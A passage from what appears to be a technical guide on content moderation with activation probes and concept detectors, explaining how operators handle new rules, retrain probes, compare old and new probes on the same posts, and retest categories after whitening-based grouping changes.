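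| New rule, no time to prepare | doesn't work | works within the existing concepts | doesn't work | works only for texts the probe passes on |

An operator can combine methods, for example by using a reader with a low probe threshold on the first day and retraining the probe over the following week.

After retraining, the most useful test compares the old and new probes on the same posts. Suppose the exception for dealers is the only change, and 100 of 100,000 old posts are dealers' offers. The new probe should stop flagging about 100 posts. If it stops flagging 400, the exception doesn't cover at least 300 of them. Some of those may be old false alarms, but a moderator should read a sample of them before the new probe goes live.

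Editing a concept rule doesn't change the detectors, so the operator only needs to test the new combination, including on ordinary traffic. Adding a concept requires retraining the shared network, which can change the results of every existing rule.

Whitening has a similar side effect when an operator groups rules into categories. For each new reply, the system picks the transform whose average activation is closest to the reply's. Adding a category can therefore move replies out of an older category and into the new one, which may use a different layer and threshold. The operator then has to retest the older categories even though their transforms haven't changed.
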